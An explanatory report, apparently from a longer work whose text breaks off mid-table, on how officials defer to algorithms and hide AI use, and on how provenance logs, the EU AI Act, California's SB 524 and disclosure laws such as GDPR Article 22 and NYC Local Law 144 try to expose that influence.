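Many governments rely on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others call for officials to keep their discretion, including the power to override the algorithm, or for their oversight to be "meaningful".

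Green argues that all of these approaches fail. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve each one. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't. They reject accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

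The usual ways to make human oversight meaningful have also performed poorly in tests. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training and explicit instructions to check an automated system have not stopped people from tending to defer to it.

Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, and people can make this shift without realising it. An official who truthfully says that she rejected the algorithm's advice may therefore not realise that seeing the score led her to give risk more weight.

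Courts sometimes rely on a judge's statement about what the sentence would have been without an algorithm. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court said it would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score must change some sentences to improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use one that may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway. Research on self-explanation also suggests that a judge may not know what she would have done without the score.

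The evidence on oversight is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Overrides are also not always mistakes, since a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may have considered something the algorithm left out. However, this would not easily explain a racial gap among people with the same score.

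In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback together made people more likely to reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them helped.

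Few offices could offer the same conditions. A benefits officer may never learn whether a claimant she refused was honest, even if an appeal fails. Officials also work under time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy from 52 to 39 per cent among people who could use the chatbot.

Green proposes shifting the burden from individual officials to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve that justification. An agency can test whether its staff catch errors by giving them cases with known answers, so this approach would not depend on officials' accounts of what influenced them.

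### The cost of admitting it

An official who knows that AI influenced her may have reasons to keep quiet. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which covers 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, reported that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16 per cent, investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use by 18 per cent, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20 per cent. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

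A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examines why disclosure affects trust. Disclosure made the work seem less typical of how people do the job, the person less committed to it, and the result less authentically theirs. These doubts could be especially damaging to officials, whose authority often depends on using their own judgement.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, compared how workers expect to be judged for using AI with how others judge them, in four experiments with more than 4,400 people. According to Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and said they would be less willing to tell colleagues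 about it. A second group of 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from another source or none.

Some of this distrust may be reasonable, as when students want a professor to read their essays and learn that software graded them. But people also judge the same work differently when they think AI produced it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read identical advice from ChatGPT, and those who believed another person had written it rated it as more effective, better in quality and more authentic.

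Keeping quiet also carries a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the AI use. A person who cares only about trust would gain by concealment if

chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure.

If disclosure reduces trust by 16 per cent and exposure reduces it by 24 per cent (the second figure is made up), concealment loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. The chance was probably much lower for most of the hidden police searches described earlier. People have other reasons to be honest, including professional rules and conscience, but this calculation shows why the greater penalty for exposure may not deter many of them. A duty to disclose could also reduce trust in those who obey it more than in those who ignore it.

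Some conditions reduce the cost:

- **The task suits AI.** In Reif and colleagues' final experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared for digital work such as sending personalised emails. Evaluators even rated AI users as slightly better suited to it.
- **The evaluator uses AI too.** When 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose daily users.
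- **The evaluator thinks well of the technology.** Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology or believed that AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.
- **The notice is short.** In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, questionnaire ratings of trust fell only after detailed disclosures. Even a one-line notice made readers check sources more often.

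The last result is encouraging because it is more important to give reviewers a reason to check than a reason to distrust, but 40 people is a small sample. A benefits claimant would also learn little about her own case from a one-line notice.

Familiarity with AI may not always remove the penalty. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and younger participants reacted more strongly than older ones. Mentioning a human expert alongside AI may not help much either. Shekar and colleagues (2025), quoted by Glessmer (2025), found that people trusted medical answers more when the label named a doctor, but not significantly more when it named a doctor assisted by AI.

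Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that employers could also make AI use normal and accepted, which could reduce the loss of trust when people disclose it.

### Surveys and counts of undeclared use

In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 per cent of employees said they had hidden their AI use and presented AI-generated work as their own. This figure includes anyone who had ever done so, whether they sent one chatbot-written email under their own name or copied every report from a chatbot.

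Survey answers can understate or overstate AI use. People who hide AI use from an employer may also hide it from a researcher, even in an anonymous survey. Others may count a sentence that AI only corrected as AI-generated work. Nobody can report an influence they didn't notice, so surveys can count only the concealment that people are aware of.

There is less evidence about judges. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of judges, prosecutors and other court professionals had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The survey did not measure whether they concealed that use. Some uses, such as tidying up a paragraph, probably did not need to be disclosed, but a chatbot's summary of a filing might have affected the outcome of a case.

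Researchers can compare declared AI use in scientific papers with signs of actual use. Ashton cites He and Bu (2026), who found that 70 per cent of 5,114 journals had adopted policies on disclosing AI use. Yet only 0.1 per cent of the post-2023 papers they checked for disclosures explicitly declared any. Authors took up AI at similar rates in journals with and without a policy.

Researchers can estimate actual use from vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If the same share applied to the papers in He and Bu's count, fewer than 1 in 100 authors who used AI declared it. This figure is only a rough guide because the two studies cover different papers.

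Most of that gap may have little to do with hidden conclusions. Vocabulary shows that a model affected the wording, but an author may have used it only to improve the English, and some journals do not require authors to disclose that use. A scientist who took a hypothesis from a chatbot and wrote every sentence herself would leave no trace in the vocabulary.

False alarms are another problem for software that classifies individual documents as human or AI writing. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written papers but flags 5 per cent of human-written ones. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 papers.

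| | 200 papers used AI | 20 papers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Human papers flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 75% |

A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total. In the first group the detector flags 20 per cent of papers, and (20 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the true share, also 20 per cent. But the correction doesn't show which 40 authors were wrongly flagged. Error rates also vary between writers. In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, several detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may do better, but an agency would still need to test them on its own staff's writing before accusing anyone.

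Ashton's paper includes an unusually full declaration of AI use. It lists four AI tools and the work they did, from drafting sections to simulating peer review, and states that the substantive arguments are the author's own. Readers can't check that last claim, and the experiments on writing assistants suggest that even a conscientious author could be wrong about it.

### Officials and unintended concealment

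How much staff can conceal without meaning to deceive depends first on what their office shows them. If the office hides the model from them, as in the earlier "enhanced check" example, all of them could fail to mention it in good faith.

The experiments don't establish what percentage of officers who see an AI's output would fail to notice its influence. They show that people can miss a strong slant and wrongly deny that it influenced them, and that warnings may not help. Most officials whose conclusions AI changed may therefore not know it. But they would still know they had seen a score, so these experiments don't excuse leaving it out.

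Officials differ from the people studied, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to them. The participants in the writing experiments had little reason to resist a suggestion about social media. An experienced officer knows her field, has to apply legal rules, and may face an appeal. But she also handles many files, often with little time, and her employer has endorsed the system that advises her. Green's review includes police and judges as well as volunteers, so professional experience does not reliably protect against this influence.

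The findings on disclosure are harder to apply to real workplaces. Reif and colleagues' participants judged strangers from short descriptions, whereas a colleague's reputation might outweigh her use of AI. An officer whose department requires her to use a model also has less reason to fear looking lazy. But her department may have a stronger reason not to mention the model, since doing so gives the claimant something to challenge.

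An agency could answer the first two questions directly. For a random sample of files, officers would record a provisional decision before seeing the score, make a final decision after seeing it, and say whether the score had changed their minds. The agency could compare their answers with the recorded decisions and count how many of the final letters mentioned the score.

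## What provenance logs can and cannot show

Such a test depends on a provenance log, a record of what somebody asked an AI system, what the system returned, who saw the result and what they did next. Staff or software record each event as it happens. With a log, reviewers depend less on an official's memory or her willingness to admit that AI influenced her.

### Decision provenance

Scientists often record where their data came from and how they processed it, so that others can repeat the work. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using such records to hold organisations responsible for automated decisions that pass through several connected systems, often run by different organisations. In one of its examples, a sensor feeds a model, the model's results go into a database, and a second model uses them to trigger an action. If the sensor is faulty, the harm may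 appear in a system whose owner does not know the sensor exists.

Decision provenance would show the whole chain, including the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, its later effects and the organisation behind each step. For the benefits office, the chain would run from the past fraud cases used to train the model to any later model trained on the refusal.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture provenance. In "disclosed" provenance, programmers decide in advance what an application will record, so it misses anything they didn't think of. In "observed" provenance, the operating system or another underlying platform records data as it moves between applications. This misses less but produces enormous records and covers only the machines it runs on. Neither method can detect what employees think or intend, so somebody has to enter that by hand.

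### A log for one refusal

Suppose the benefits office in the invented case adopts a log that combines automatic and manual entries. It also changes its procedure, so that the officer doesn't see the score until she has given a first view. The same claim might then produce this log:

| | Time | Made by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | Software | Fraud model 4.2 reads the application form (copy attached) and returns 0.87 |
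| 2 | 9.01 | Software | The case system assigns the file to Officer 31 by rotation and hides the score |
| 3 | 9.15 | Officer 31 | First view: approve. I checked the identity document and the tenancy agreement. She moved in 11 days after the tenancy began, which is common |
| 4 | 9.16 | Software | The score appears on Officer 31's screen |
| 5 | 10.50 | Software | Officer 31 closes the bank statements, which she opened at 9.20 |
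| 6 | 10.55 | Officer 31 | Decision: refuse. Reasons: inconsistent dates and undeclared income (deposits of £140 and £200) |
| 7 | 11.10 | Officer 31 | Draft letter, which mentions the score |
| 8 | 14.30 | Supervisor 4 | Deletes the mention of the score and approves the letter |

The claimant can now argue that the officer would have paid her without the score. At 9.15 the officer had noticed the difference in dates and didn't think it mattered, but an hour and forty minutes later it was a reason for refusal. The officer found the deposits in a search she began four minutes after the score appeared. Entry 8 also protects the officer, because it shows that she disclosed the score and her supervisor took it out.

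The log records the input because the score may rest on a mistake, such as somebody else's address. It records the version number because the office may retrain the model, and an auditor needs to test the version that produced the 0.87 score. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts treat it as part of the administrative record. The version number would link this refusal to the right part of the dossier.

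A fuller log would list the checks that the file passed, since one failure in twenty checks is less significant than one failure in five, and would give the source of each piece of evidence. In *Split the Labor*, a paper on software that draws conclusions from many documents, Wu (2026) attaches a provenance field to every finding so that the software can avoid counting sources with a common origin as independent corroboration. In a face-search case, such a field would show a court that the search result and the witness's choice both depend on the suspect's appearance.

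### Recording a view before seeing the score

The officer's first view helps a reviewer tell corroboration from influence. Four files might all receive a score of 0.87 and end differently:

| First view | What happened next | Final decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because she owns the flat | Officer saw the score | Refuse, for the same reason | The score agreed with a conclusion the officer had already reached |
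| Approve | Officer saw the score and searched the bank statements | Refuse | The score influenced the decision |
| Approve | Officer saw the score, then the landlord phoned to say the agreement was forged | Refuse | The phone call may explain the change |
| Approve | Officer saw the score | Approve | The score did not change the result |

An officer may also change her mind just from looking at a file twice. To measure this, the office could withhold the score in a random half of its high-scoring files and still ask for a second look. Suppose officers first want to approve 200 files in each half, then switch to refusal in 60 where they see the score and in 10 where they don't. The score then accounts for about 50 of the 60 switches, or 83 per cent. A claimant whose officer switched after seeing the score could say that it probably made the difference, but nobody could tell whether her file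 was among the 50 or the other 10.

Asking officers for a first view may affect their decisions. An officer who has written "approve" may be reluctant to change her mind even when the score is right. Others may save time by typing "undecided" on every file, though an auditor could easily count how often they do it.

A first view also does not show the model's role in choosing the file. In the British system for benefit advances, an officer could sincerely record "refuse" as her own first view of a request she examined only because the model selected it. The log therefore needs an entry like the second one above, showing how the file reached her.

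### Detecting later changes to the log

The office could rewrite entry 3 after the claimant appeals. Linked cryptographic hashes make this easier to detect. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find different data that produce it too. The program links the entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

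hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

hash 4 = H(hash 3, entry 4)

H stands for the calculation. If someone changes "approve" to "doubtful" in entry 3, the entry no longer matches hash 3. If they also replace hash 3, hash 4 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash up to entry 8 and produce a consistent forgery. To prevent this, somebody outside the office needs a copy of the last hash. The office could send it to an auditor each day or print it on the refusal letter. If the log given to the tribunal ends in a different hash from the one on the letter, the claimant can show that somebody altered the log after the letter went out.

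Hashes can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If the officer saw the score on a colleague's screen at 9.10 and typed "refuse" at 9.15, the log would wrongly present "refuse" as a view formed before seeing the score, and the hash chain would still be unbroken. Hashes also don't reveal events that nobody recorded.

### Approval times and override rates

Auditors can compare logs from thousands of files to see how officers generally respond to a model. They often start with the agreement rate, the share of files in which the final decision matches the model's recommendation. A high rate may mean that officers approve whatever the model recommends, but it may also mean that both are usually right. Suppose an officer and a model judge the same files separately, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no decisions, they agree when both are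 right or both are wrong:

(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

They would agree on about 90 per cent of files even if the officer never saw the model's answer.

The agreement rate is more informative when read alongside the officers' first views. The table shows two imaginary offices that each decided 1,000 files. For simplicity, no officer who initially agreed with the model later disagreed with it.

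| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| First view agreed with the model | 800 | 940 |
| First view differed, and the officer switched to the model's answer | 150 | 10 |
| First view differed, and the officer overrode the model | 50 | 50 |
| Final agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of disagreements in which the officer switched | 75% | 17% |

The offices have the same agreement rate and the same 5 per cent override rate, but the model changed far more decisions in Office A. That could be good if the model was right in most of the disagreements. To find out, the office could give staff old files with known answers and attach a wrong score to some.

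Approval times have a similar weakness. Many twenty-second approvals are good evidence that nobody read the files, but a long time could mean careful independent work, a search that the score prompted, or an interruption. Comparing times for similar files with different scores is more useful. If officers spend ten minutes on files that score below 0.2 and ninety minutes on those above 0.8, the model determines who gets a thorough search, even if officers often overrule it.

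### Draft One and its missing drafts

Draft One, Axon's report-writing software for police, shows how much a log depends on what its designers choose to save. When EFF investigated it in July 2025, the AI's draft disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. EFF pointed out that if an officer's testimony contradicted her report, she could blame the AI and nobody could easily disprove it.

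Some departments couldn't list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each one to include a sentence about Draft One and could search for those words. Axon kept its own list of these reports and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

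California then passed SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Under the law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the draft was based on. The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true.

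The audit trail does not have to show later edits. An earlier version of the bill also required a record of who made changes (BillTrack50), but the Assembly narrowed the requirement (California Legislature, 2025). A lawyer can still compare the first draft with the signed report, but can't tell from the two texts whether the officer or a supervisor made a change.

The law also applies only to software that drafts reports from camera footage or from an officer's dictated report. It would probably not cover a detective who typed notes into an ordinary chatbot and asked for a narrative, or one who described a face-recognition system as a "credible source".

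### What Draft One saves now

Axon has since added a way to keep original drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the feature helps agencies comply with new laws on draft retention and is off by default so that they can update their policies first. California agencies that use Draft One must turn the feature on or keep the drafts some other way.

Even with the feature on, the original draft can combine the AI's account of the audio with details that the officer typed or dictated before Draft One wrote it. Axon does not store these details, although the audit trail shows that the officer supplied some. If a draft says that a man made a threatening gesture, a reader can't tell whether the AI inferred it from the audio or the officer added it.

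Other settings affect how long a draft is kept. An agency can have the software delete drafts along with the footage they are based on. That setting would break California's rule if the agency keeps reports longer than footage, and the guide advises such agencies not to use it. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative while partially sealing an incident deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded it first.

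The audit trail can reveal some misuse. By default, Draft One does not write drafts for felonies or for incidents that led to an arrest. The trail records the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, so a supervisor can see when an officer was blocked, changed those details and tried again.

Agencies can also test whether officers read their drafts. One setting inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer deletes them. An officer who does so has at least skimmed the text, but may not have noticed a plausible mistake about who threw the first punch. Another setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words around counts towards the total, so meeting the requirement doesn't prove that the officer corrected any mistakes.

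The company can learn about these edits too. In a document about its analysis of Draft One edits, Axon (2025) told agencies that they could withdraw at any time, but that it would keep the de-identified insights indefinitely.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of decision than SB 524, but its logging duties do not apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, migration and public benefits. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article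 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. The log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A defence lawyer with this log would know that a search had taken place and whom to question. But the required fields don't include the other possible matches the search returned, which Willie Lynch needed in Florida to argue that police had the wrong man.

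For other systems, Article 12 does not mention what the human reviewer thought or did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is therefore not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It proposes recording when authority passes between them, whether the system played its declared role, when people checked or corrected it, and who owned the final decision. The list is sensible but goes well beyond the article's wording. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign people to oversee a high-risk system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight, but that a named reviewer with defined powers and a record of what happened might.

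The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026), six days before the deadline. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities for making compliance harder than expected. In December 2026, the position is as follows:

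| Rule | Status | What it requires | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 524 | In force since 1 January 2026 | First AI draft, user and footage | As long as the official report |
| EU logging duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as policing and benefits | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Automatic event logs | Six months |
| EU logging duties for AI in products under existing safety laws (Annex I) | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Automatic event logs | Six months |

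Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new date for Annex III, and the amended *Article 113* gives both dates. According to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and asylum, have even longer, until 31 December 2030, if they are in use before 2 August 2027.

Six months may also be too short, although some organisations will have to keep logs for longer because the period should suit the system's purpose. The humanities grantees waited about nine months for the documents that revealed ChatGPT's role. They had already sued, and parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant records. But a benefits claimant who has never heard of the fraud model may let the six months pass without asking for any records.

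### What stays outside the log

An official can photograph a file and question a chatbot about it on her own phone. The office's software would record that she opened the file and later wrote a refusal, but not that she used the chatbot in between. The chatbot's provider may have a copy of the conversation, but an investigator would need to know which account to ask about, and the official may have deleted the conversation. A ban on chatbots could push more use onto private accounts. An approved tool that keeps a log gives staff a convenient alternative, but anyone who wants to avoid the log can still use their own phone.

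The institution under review usually decides what to log, who may read the log and what to hand over. Singh and colleagues warn that this creates mixed incentives, because the records may expose an institution to serious consequences or clear it of blame. An institution that expects to look bad could record as little as the law allows. In the humanities case, the government's first administrative record left out Fox's spreadsheet. Hashes would not have revealed the omission, since nobody had altered the spreadsheet. The plaintiffs needed a judge who could order a proper search.

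A detailed log also creates risks for the people in it. The sample log contains a claimant's bank details and an officer's unguarded first impression. If officers expect lawyers to read every first view, they may write defensively or avoid committing themselves. California deals with part of this problem by not counting an AI draft as an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat the AI's mistake as the officer's earlier testimony. A similar rule for first views might make officers more candid. Institutions may also claim legal privilege over first views, as the government did for some documents in the humanities case.

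Claimants may also need other people's logs, for example to show that applicants with similar discrepancies and low scores were paid. The office can't simply hand over other applicants' files, but an independent auditor could read them and report the totals.

Even a complete log doesn't prove that an AI output influenced the official who saw it. The sample log shows that the score was on the officer's screen from 9.16, but not that she thought about it. The order of events will usually be the best evidence available. When an officer switches from approval to refusal soon after seeing a score, it seems fair to expect the office to show what else changed her mind. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence that the score had no influence, since an officer who refuses both before and after seeing it may still have become more confident or chosen harsher words. The log should also include suggestions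 that officials saw and rejected, since the experiments with writing assistants suggest that these can also influence people.

### Testing the log on real cases

The sample log's fields can apply to the earlier cases, although the hidden source in the surveillance cases was not always a computer system.

| Case | What the log would have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tips and Hemisphere | The tip that led to a traffic stop, or the Hemisphere result that led to a second subpoena | The tip's source, if the only log was that of a local officer who had never learned it |
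| Face searches, including *Lynch* and *Woodruff* | The image, the full list of candidates, who chose the suspect, and that the search came before the identification | Whether the witness would have picked the same person without the resemblance |
| Humanities grants | Fox's question, ChatGPT's answers, and that McDonald received the rationales without their source | Which grants DOGE would have cancelled anyway, and what officials said on Signal |
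| Maccabi Tel Aviv fans | The time of the Copilot query and the path of its claims into the letter and the later paper | The whole query, if the officer made it outside the force's logged systems |

The log would have been most informative in the face-search cases, because police ran the searches on official systems and the order of events mattered. In *Woodruff*, a magistrate who saw the log would have known that the victim's choice came after a search that returned 73 candidates.

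In the humanities case, NEH staff had recorded something like a first view by rating many grants "N/A" before Fox consulted ChatGPT, but Fox recorded no first view of his own. Without one, a log could show that he copied ChatGPT's answers but not what he would have decided without them.

A log in the Birmingham case would have shown whether the Copilot query came before or after the advisory group's meeting on 7 October, where the police warned of disorder from Maccabi's fans. But because the use was unauthorised, the query might not have been logged. A rule requiring a source for every factual claim in a police paper would have been a useful backup, since no officer could have cited a genuine record of the supposed match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv.

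Provenance logs would have helped least in the surveillance cases. The DEA already kept request forms for its call database, but defendants did not know there was a record to ask for.

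## How disclosure mandates are triggered, obeyed and enforced

A log helps only people who know to ask for it. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell an affected person, a court or the public about the use of an AI system. Its trigger is the wording that determines which uses the duty covers. Many triggers depend on how much the AI contributed to a decision, and presenting an AI's conclusion as human reasoning hides that contribution.

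### One rejected application

Suppose a company is hiring payroll managers in New York and Frankfurt and handles both jobs in the same way. Software from an outside vendor ranks the 80 applicants for each job, and the hiring manager sees the ranking before he reads the applications. He spends 15 minutes on each of the top ten and about two minutes on each of the rest. Marta is ranked 64th. She has run a payroll for 300 people, but this is on her second page and he misses it. He rejects her and writes, "Too little experience with large payrolls." If she had been ranked sixth, he would have read the second page and interviewed her.

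Under company policy, managers make all hiring decisions, and the ranking is one of five criteria worth 20 per cent each. Marta's right to be told about the ranking depends on which city she applied in and on a few words in each law.

### "Solely" and "draws strongly"

In Frankfurt, the company must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that makes such decisions must disclose that it does so and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

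The company would reply that a manager read Marta's application and could have interviewed her. Guidance from European data-protection regulators doesn't count token involvement as human involvement, so the dispute would be about whether the manager's two minutes were more than token. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, says the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports that many scholars doubt the GDPR gives people an effective right to an explanation, partly because of this word.

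The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) widened the trigger for disclosure in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

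The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision if a client such as a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the woman because it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it because it wouldn't have known how the score worked.

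Marta could argue that the vendor is in SCHUFA's position and the company that rejected her is in the bank's. If managers interview nine of the top ten applicants and only one of the other 70, her argument looks strong, although the same pattern could arise if managers and software independently preferred the same people. But she would need those figures, and she has only the rejection. The ruling also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it doesn't clearly settle cases where a company's staff use ranking software the company built itself.

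### "Substantially assist or replace"

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

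The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, defined that phrase in its final rule. An employer must do one of three things:

1. rely on the tool's output alone;
2. give the output more weight than any other criterion; or
3. use the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

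The company does none of these. Its manager considered other factors, the ranking has the same weight as each of the other four criteria, and he had not already reached a conclusion that the ranking could overrule. With each criterion weighted at 20 per cent, the company can use the software without telling anyone, but it would have to notify Marta if it raised the ranking's weight to 24 per cent and lowered the others to 19 per cent each.

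Official weights can also leave out much of a ranking's influence. Suppose the manager marks each criterion out of ten, and Marta's rank gets her 2 where a high rank would have got her 9. That lowers her overall score by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 points. If seeing the rank also leads him to mark her 2 points lower on each of the other four criteria, her score falls by another 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points. More than half of the ranking's effect then comes through marks that look independent of it.

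The research institute Data & Society warned about the narrow definition in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, while the rule was still a draft. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, writing from the employers' side, later confirmed that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role. Proposed state laws would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

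The rule is broader in another respect, because screening at any stage of hiring counts as an employment decision, according to DCWP's official questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). If the software had rejected the bottom 70 applicants by itself, the company would have needed an audit and a notice. The law doesn't apply if a manager skims those 70 files first, even if he rejects the same people.

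### "Assist in making decisions"

The EU AI Act has a much wider trigger. Article 26(11) applies to organisations that use listed high-risk systems to "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people. The list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A ranking assists the manager if he consults it, whatever its official weight, so the company would have to tell Marta that it had used the system on her. It would also have to state the system's purpose and the type of decision, according to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), but it would not have to tell her that she came 64th.

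For more detail, Marta would need to rely on Article 86, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the decision was based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the person must also consider the effect adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The company could answer that it rejected Marta because of her experience rather than the ranking. She would then have to argue about the ranking's role before she could get an explanation of it.

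Neither right helps her yet. The postponement to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems also covers Article 26, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so in practice it takes effect for hiring systems only on the later date, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

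American states have tried both wide and narrow wording. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered AI output that assisted in an important decision and could alter the outcome, which describes Marta's ranking well. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. In California, employers who screen applicants with AI face an increasingly complex set of rules, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). One set, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. These rules don't apply if a person who can interpret the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the result.

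| Rule | What the trigger asks | Marta's case | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
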